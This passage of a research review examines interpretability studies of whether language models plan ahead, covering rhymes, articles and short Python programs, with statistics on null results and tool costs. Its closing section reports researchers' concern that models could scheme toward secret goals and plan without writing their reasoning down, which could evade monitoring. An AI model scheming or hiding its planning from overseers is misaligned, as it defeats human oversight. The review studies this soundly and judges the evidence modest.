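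Kim and Lee conclude that models predict the noun and use its initial sound to choose the article. But the high rates could have another explanation. In the late layers, the hidden state probably already contains the choice of article, which is a good clue to the next word's initial sound. If the map learned to use that clue, changing $h$ along $s$ would alter the article directly. The steering effect occurs only in late layers, which fits this explanation too. A direct-effects test like Hanna and Ameisen's would help distinguish the two explanations.

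Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. They therefore studied how small models get the article right and did not measure how often they do so. Their results need not conflict with the zero recall of "an" in the smallest Qwen-3 models.

### Local plans such as "in the night"

Qwen-3 may plan somewhat further ahead when it writes couplets. A few of the couplets' attribution graphs contain "say X" features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features could make a model prepare for a word outside poetry. They took the ten words with the most such features in each model and boosted the features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original activations on 100 TinyStories inputs. One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but with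 the "night" features boosted, the model wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

They then checked whether the output contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and had changed in a way that prepared for it. Claude judged coherence. It agreed with human ratings on 80 of 100 sampled outputs, and most of its errors were accepting incoherent text. The researchers themselves judged whether the text prepared for the word, using 100 outputs per model drawn from those that had passed the first two checks.

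Larger models produced the target word more often, and their coherent outputs were more likely to prepare for it, but coherence did not improve with size. Even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs met all three conditions. Stronger steering could also make a model insert the word where it didn't fit, or write only that word.

The experiment shows that larger models can sometimes build a phrase around a word that researchers impose on them, but not how often they do this on their own. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may also work by promoting common phrases that end in the target word, though they describe their uncertainty as high.

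### Planning in short Python programs

Nainani and colleagues found no plan in Gemma-2-2B's carrot couplet, but with the same pipeline they found planning in some of its code. They used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python tasks with automatic tests, and analysed 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 out of the comparison.

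One task is to sort a list of pairs, such as ('English', 88), by the second value. Python counts from zero, so the second value of a pair `x` is `x[1]`. After `return sorted(marks`, the model writes `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When it is about to write the comma, features at "sorted" already promote the "1" that comes several tokens later.

When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function. This meets all their criteria, because the next token changed, the tokens in between changed, and "1" disappeared. The shortened program sorts by subject name and fails the tests. The "1" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model couldn't have copied it.

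However, the earliest feature is in the model's first layer, where little computation has taken place, so it might represent a general association between sorting and the index 1 rather than a plan for this program. Suppressing it could remove the idea of sorting by a particular value, and with it the "1".

Another example can't be planning as described. The task begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the correct formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find". But at "find" the model has not yet processed "the nth tetrahedral number", and attention cannot draw on later words, so its hidden state there can't contain a plan for this formula, even if suppressing a feature at that point changes the code. The criteria can therefore count a feature as planning merely because the model needs it to produce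 the right answer.

A third case is more convincing. The task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model begins with `digits.sort()`. A feature in layer 17 promotes "sort" just before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a program that finds only the largest digit.

Nainani and colleagues exclude the "can't say" cases from their figures. In one case, the features promoted "for", which was already in the prompt. In others, steering produced rows of quotation marks or "the" repeated over and over.

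They then gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature corrected the answer. On the digits task, the model aimed for "max" instead of sorting.

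Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. That is plausible, but the planning tasks may simply have been harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score doesn't rule this out, because the researchers selected only tasks it could solve. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuning had mixed effects in Qwen-3, where the base models were slightly better at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is".

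### How the short-range results bear on rhyme

The article results make the weak evidence of planning in Qwen-3's couplets more informative. Hanna and Ameisen used the same models and transcoders for both tasks, and with articles they detected a planned word and its effect on an earlier one. Their methods can therefore find backward planning in Qwen-3 14B. The comparison isn't exact, since features for rhyme sounds are harder to identify than features for words such as "accountant".

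The two tasks also give a model different reasons to plan. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", which isn't in the prompt, and it can't choose reliably without working out the noun or at least its initial sound. In a couplet, the model can wait until it needs the rhyme sound and then retrieve it from the first line.

A model that plans its articles may not plan rhymes in the same way. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry information about the rhyme contribute little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 matters more.

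Ordinary pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan further ahead. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still receives "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen think that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could increase this pressure, because the model then has to continue from what it has already written.

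## What weaker and negative results show

Qwen-3 14B can represent "accountant" before it writes "an", but it seldom prepares a line of verse for its rhyme the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the carrot couplet. Open models may plan less because they are too small, rhyme too badly, come from the wrong model family or were trained in ways that did little to reward planning. Or they may have plans that the available methods miss. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the tests, because no published study has run the same rhyme test on Claude 3.5 Haiku and an open model.

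### Model size

The evidence that model size matters comes mostly from comparisons within a model family. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models planned their choice of "a" or "an" more reliably. In Ma and Rui's patching tests, the line break controlled the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in Gemma-3-12B.

Model size explains much less across families. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B are larger than Gemma-3-27B, yet patching their line breaks had almost no effect. Gemma2 9B is far smaller than all three, but Maar and colleagues could steer its rhymes from the line break.

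It is also unclear how much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku is. Jacopin's estimate, 100 to 1,000 times the size of his own models, could mean anything from 60 billion to 2.6 trillion parameters. At the low end, Haiku would be smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, so size could not explain the difference between those two.

None of the rhyme studies has tested whether the middle of a line sets up its rhyme in an open model with more than 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only at the line break. Backward planning in couplets could still appear in larger models.

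### Rhyming ability

Researchers can find few rhyme plans in a model that rarely rhymes. Maar and colleagues report that all their rhyme measures correlate. Models that rhyme more often also tend to react to steering earlier in the line and to write middle words that favour the rhyme. But this correlation comes partly from how the regeneration rate is calculated. The rate covers all of a model's couplets, including those that don't rhyme, so a weak rhymer would score low even if it planned every rhyme it produced.

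Poor rhyming plausibly explains some of the null results in the smallest models, but not the most informative ones. Gemma-3-12B switched to the new rhyme in 90% of couplets when Ma and Rui patched the last word, and in none when they patched the line break. When they patched the last word one layer at a time, patching the best layer produced the new rhyme in 91% of couplets for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 86% for the 70-billion-parameter one, so these models can clearly rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning only in couplets that had rhymed, and still found little.

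### Model family and training

Both open models with a strong line-break effect are Gemmas. This suggests that something in Google's design or training contributes to the effect, but nobody has identified it, and two models are weak evidence of a pattern.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had no pronounced effect in Qwen or Llama models. One possible explanation is tokenization, since Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge a comma with the line break after it and Gemma-3 does not. However, the first lines they print do not end in a comma, so there was nothing to merge.

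Instruction tuning is another possible cause. Maar and colleagues found that it raises scores on their planning measures, and they suggest that typical post-training may boost planning. But the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B also respond to line-break steering, so they must have acquired that mechanism in pretraining. Pretraining data and architecture remain possible causes, and the published experiments can't separate their effects.

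### What next-token training rewards

Next-token training gives a model some reason to plan, though not much. Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ the next token and $w$ the word that will end the line. Then

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_w p(w\mid c)\;p(x\mid w,c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line is equally likely to end in "rabbit" or "habit", and that the next word is "like" 30% of the time if the line ends in "rabbit" and 6% if it ends in "habit". The right prediction for "like" is then 18%. A model can reach it by representing both endings and working backwards, or by learning directly that "like" follows this kind of text about 18% of the time. Both methods give the same training loss here, so planning lowers the loss only where it predicts better than the shortcut.

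Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, point out that pretraining never makes a model continue from its own mistakes. This applies to verse too. The lines in the training text were usually written by someone who already had the rhyme in mind, so the model gets little practice at recovering when it has begun a line badly.

This may well explain why planning is rare, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku differs, because Haiku's training is also based on next-token prediction. It could account for the difference only if Haiku had more of some other training, such as reinforcement learning on its own output. The Claude study doesn't compare Haiku with an earlier version, so there is no direct evidence of this.

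### Plans that the instruments could miss

Transcoders may lack features for some plans. Lindsey and colleagues offer this as one reason they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and the open transcoders are much smaller than theirs. Transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structures, according to the review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. For example, other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a set of "lookup table" features instead. If a model stored rhyme sounds in a similarly continuous way, the transcoder's features might show only fragments of them.

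Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), Lindsey and colleagues found that a crucial interaction between the "antonym" and "large" features seemed to work by changing attention patterns, which their graph could not show. They call the case a kind of counterexample to their method. Qwen-3's couplets depend on a similar step, in which attention heads near the end of the second line attend to the first line.

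Finally, a plan stored in features that don't directly promote a word would have escaped Jacopin's steering tests.

Activation patching avoids all three problems and, like the transcoder tests, mostly shows that the line break has little control over the rhyme. So faulty transcoders can't be the whole explanation. But the first line's last word may outweigh the patched line break. Researchers could test this by patching the line break while blocking later tokens from attending to the last word. If Qwen3-32B then adopted the new rhyme, its line break would hold a usable copy of the rhyme information that is normally unused or outweighed.

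### How much a null result rules out

When an experiment finds no hits at all, the number of trials sets a limit on how common hits could be. If each of $n$ independent lines had a probability $p$ of switching rhyme, the probability of seeing no switches would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

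With 20 lines, the limit is about 15% (14% without the approximation). With 720 lines, it is about 0.4%. Jacopin gives higher thresholds, 40% (8 of 20 lines) and 1.3% (9 of 720), because he asks how many steered lines would have to switch before the confidence intervals with and without steering no longer overlapped. His thresholds assume that no lines switch without steering.

The 720 lines in his clearest null, for the injected word "can", come from only four poems, so they carry less information than 720 lines from different poems. With $m$ lines per poem and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number of independent lines is roughly

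$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is 180. Nobody has measured $\rho$, so the table gives the limit for several values.

| Correlation between lines from one poem | Effective number of lines | Upper limit on the switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 258 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 8% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

The last row is the extreme case, in which every line from a poem switches or none does. Even then, four poems with no response would be good evidence against an effect as common as the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported, because at that rate the chance that none of the four responded would be below 1%. They would be poor evidence against an effect that occurs in a quarter of poems.

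A search for planned words that finds nothing is stronger evidence against planning when it covers more poems. Suppose a model plans as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and researchers can detect a plan in half of its poems. They would find nothing in a single poem 50% of the time, but nothing in five poems only $0.5^5$ of the time, or about 3%. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to plan like this or never plan should lower the probability that it plans from 50% to 33% after one null poem, and to 3% after five.

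Nainani and colleagues searched for a plan in one poem in Gemma-2-2B, so their negative result is weak evidence by itself. It is slightly stronger than a negative result on a random poem would be, because they used the carrot prompt, which is known to lead at least one model to plan. But their tools may be less sensitive than Anthropic's. If the tools could detect a plan in only a quarter of a planning model's poems, they would find none in five poems 24% of the time, and it would take eleven poems to bring this below 5%.

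Hanna and Ameisen's null result for Qwen-3 doesn't have this weakness, because they studied up to 100 couplets per model. If they missed widespread planning, the cause must be something that affects nearly every couplet, such as the choice of transcoder, which testing more poems would not fix.

### Dead salmons and false positives

Interpretability methods can also find mechanisms that don't exist. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many comparisons.

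Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence.

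Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the first kind of error. Searching all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B at two positions involves 124 comparisons, about six of which would pass at p < 0.05 by chance. The large steering effects in the rhyme studies would remain significant after this correction. According to Méloux and colleagues, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

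The line-break probes could be such a case. Even in a transformer with random weights, attention carries some information about the last word into the line break, and that word is a strong clue to the rhyme. Ma and Rui compared their probes with probes on general text but report no test on a randomised model. If probes on a randomised model were similarly accurate, the probe results would not be evidence of planning. This would not affect their patching result for Gemma-3-27B.

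These tests often take little compute. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomising the weights of a whole network or one block, rotating the hidden states at random, or shuffling the labels. Many of these tests need no retraining. With $B$ random versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

Jacopin's controls with random features suggested that his sweep mainly located the token where steering has the strongest effect. Méloux and colleagues would class this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim about it.

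The same controls make the Claude sweep more convincing. Steering worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku at an early token and not at the end of the line, while random features in Jacopin's models showed the opposite pattern. However, Lindsey and colleagues don't describe a random-feature control for their sweep, so Haiku may differ from the small models in where steering works best.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss overdetermination, where several mechanisms in a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Gemma-3-27B is an example, since it can get the rhyme from the line break or from the last word. Disabling one route may change nothing even if the model was using it, and researchers who each tested a different route could describe different circuits, all with good evidence. More targeted interventions, such as patching one token while blocking the other, might solve this problem, but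 better statistics don't.

### Generalising from one closed model

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that mechanisms like those in their case studies operate elsewhere, but say they cannot guarantee it. Their caution was justified, since most of the open models tested in the rhyme studies, unlike Haiku, do not hold rhymes at the line break.

Other findings have generalised better across models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit Gemma-2-2B uses to work out the capital of the state containing Dallas resembles Claude's, despite the difference in size. Unless a model has memorised the answer, it has to identify Texas before it can answer "Austin", so it has few other ways to do the task. Rhyming is different because a model has an easy alternative to planning. Circuits may generalise best where a task can be solved in only one practical way, though a few examples can't establish this.

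Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives some idea of how closely a replication should be expected to match. It studies GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, in which earlier researchers had already identified neurons that help complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and traced the same task. As expected, it found features that were active before larger numbers. But the most influential one promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, sometimes promoting 62 after 90, whereas the effect of the known neurons depends on the starting year. So circuit tracing may recover only part of a mechanism even when researchers already know it and study the same model, and some differences between published circuits for Claude and Qwen-3 could come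 from the tools.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research assessed such replications in the review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced. They were broadly positive, but they described attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Their open questions, five months after the Claude study, included when models form plans and how rich those plans can be. So it seems right to treat the rhyme result as a hypothesis about other models, which researchers have to test in each one.

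### What the open tools cover and cost

The open transcoders used in the rhyme studies only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the most interesting cases are not yet covered. Researchers can also make graphs online. When Lin (2025) announced this option for Qwen3-4B in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, prompts could have up to 64 tokens, plenty for a couplet, but users could not yet steer the model.

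Using existing transcoders takes fairly little compute. Hanna and Ameisen say their experiments need at least 40 gigabytes of graphics memory and take about a day on one Nvidia H200 chip. They recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

Training new transcoders for a larger model takes far more compute, especially if they are cross-layer. A cross-layer feature needs output weights for every layer it writes to, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets of output weights, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. For Gemma-3-27B, that is 1,953 sets instead of 62. With 16,384 features per layer, a modest number, the cross-layer output weights alone would come to about 172 billion parameters, over six times as many as the model has. Per-layer transcoders of the same width would need about 5.5 billion, so they are a much more realistic way to study a model of this size.

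Hanna and Ameisen blame the scarcity of large-scale circuit studies on a lack of open transcoders for large models. They also cite recent work suggesting that researchers may be able to trace circuits through a model's own neurons, without a transcoder. This method would make it easier to compare Gemma-3-27B with Llama-3.1-70B, the pair for which an explanation would be most valuable.

### Tracing attention

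Newer tools address the problem of fixed attention patterns. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a method from the research group OpenMOSS that breaks both attention and MLPs into sparse features. The method also includes QK tracing, which estimates why a head attends from one token to another.

The idea behind QK tracing is that a head's attention score depends on a product of two vectors. If the hidden state at the current token is approximately a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $w_i$, and the one at an earlier token a sum with activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$, the score (before scaling) is approximately

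$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;(W_Q w_i)\cdot(W_K v_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices the head uses to compute its queries and keys. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For Qwen-3's couplets, a large term for "near the end of a line" at the current token and "end of a line" at the earlier one would directly support Hanna and Ameisen's account of why the model looks back. They could only infer this from what happened when they changed the features.

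In April 2026, Lin and colleagues provided these graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, a poor model for studying rhyme because it often fails to rhyme and responded to only 15% of Ma and Rui's last-word patches. Gemma-3-27B would be a much better subject because its attention carries rhyme information to the line break. An attention feature might show whether the model stores a sound or a whole word.

Attention tracing could therefore explain how the known routes work, and it might reveal plans that MLP features don't capture. It would not change the patching results, which already include all of attention's effects.

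### The safety claims

Several of the researchers connect this work to AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen are concerned about scheming, in which a model works toward a secret goal. Researchers have caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning, but this method might miss a model that planned well without writing anything down. Nainani and colleagues raise a similar concern about hidden planning, and Ma and Rui argue that testing only a model's behaviour may underestimate how much it plans.

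Their evidence supports only a modest version of this concern. A rhyme is one word, usually fewer than ten words away, and the visible first line determines its sound. Scheming would require a model to pursue a goal across many steps while hiding it. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 and call its planning abilities nascent, though they recommend monitoring these abilities as models grow. Maar and colleagues write that implicit planning may have critical safety consequences in some domains, but they say in their impact statement that no particular consequence needs highlighting.

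The methods may matter more for safety than the rhymes do. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing circuits back from a general action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, instead of from a single word. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the model's activations that represents the action. With a rhyme, they already know which word to trace and can check the result with a pronouncing dictionary, but they would have neither advantage with a hidden goal.
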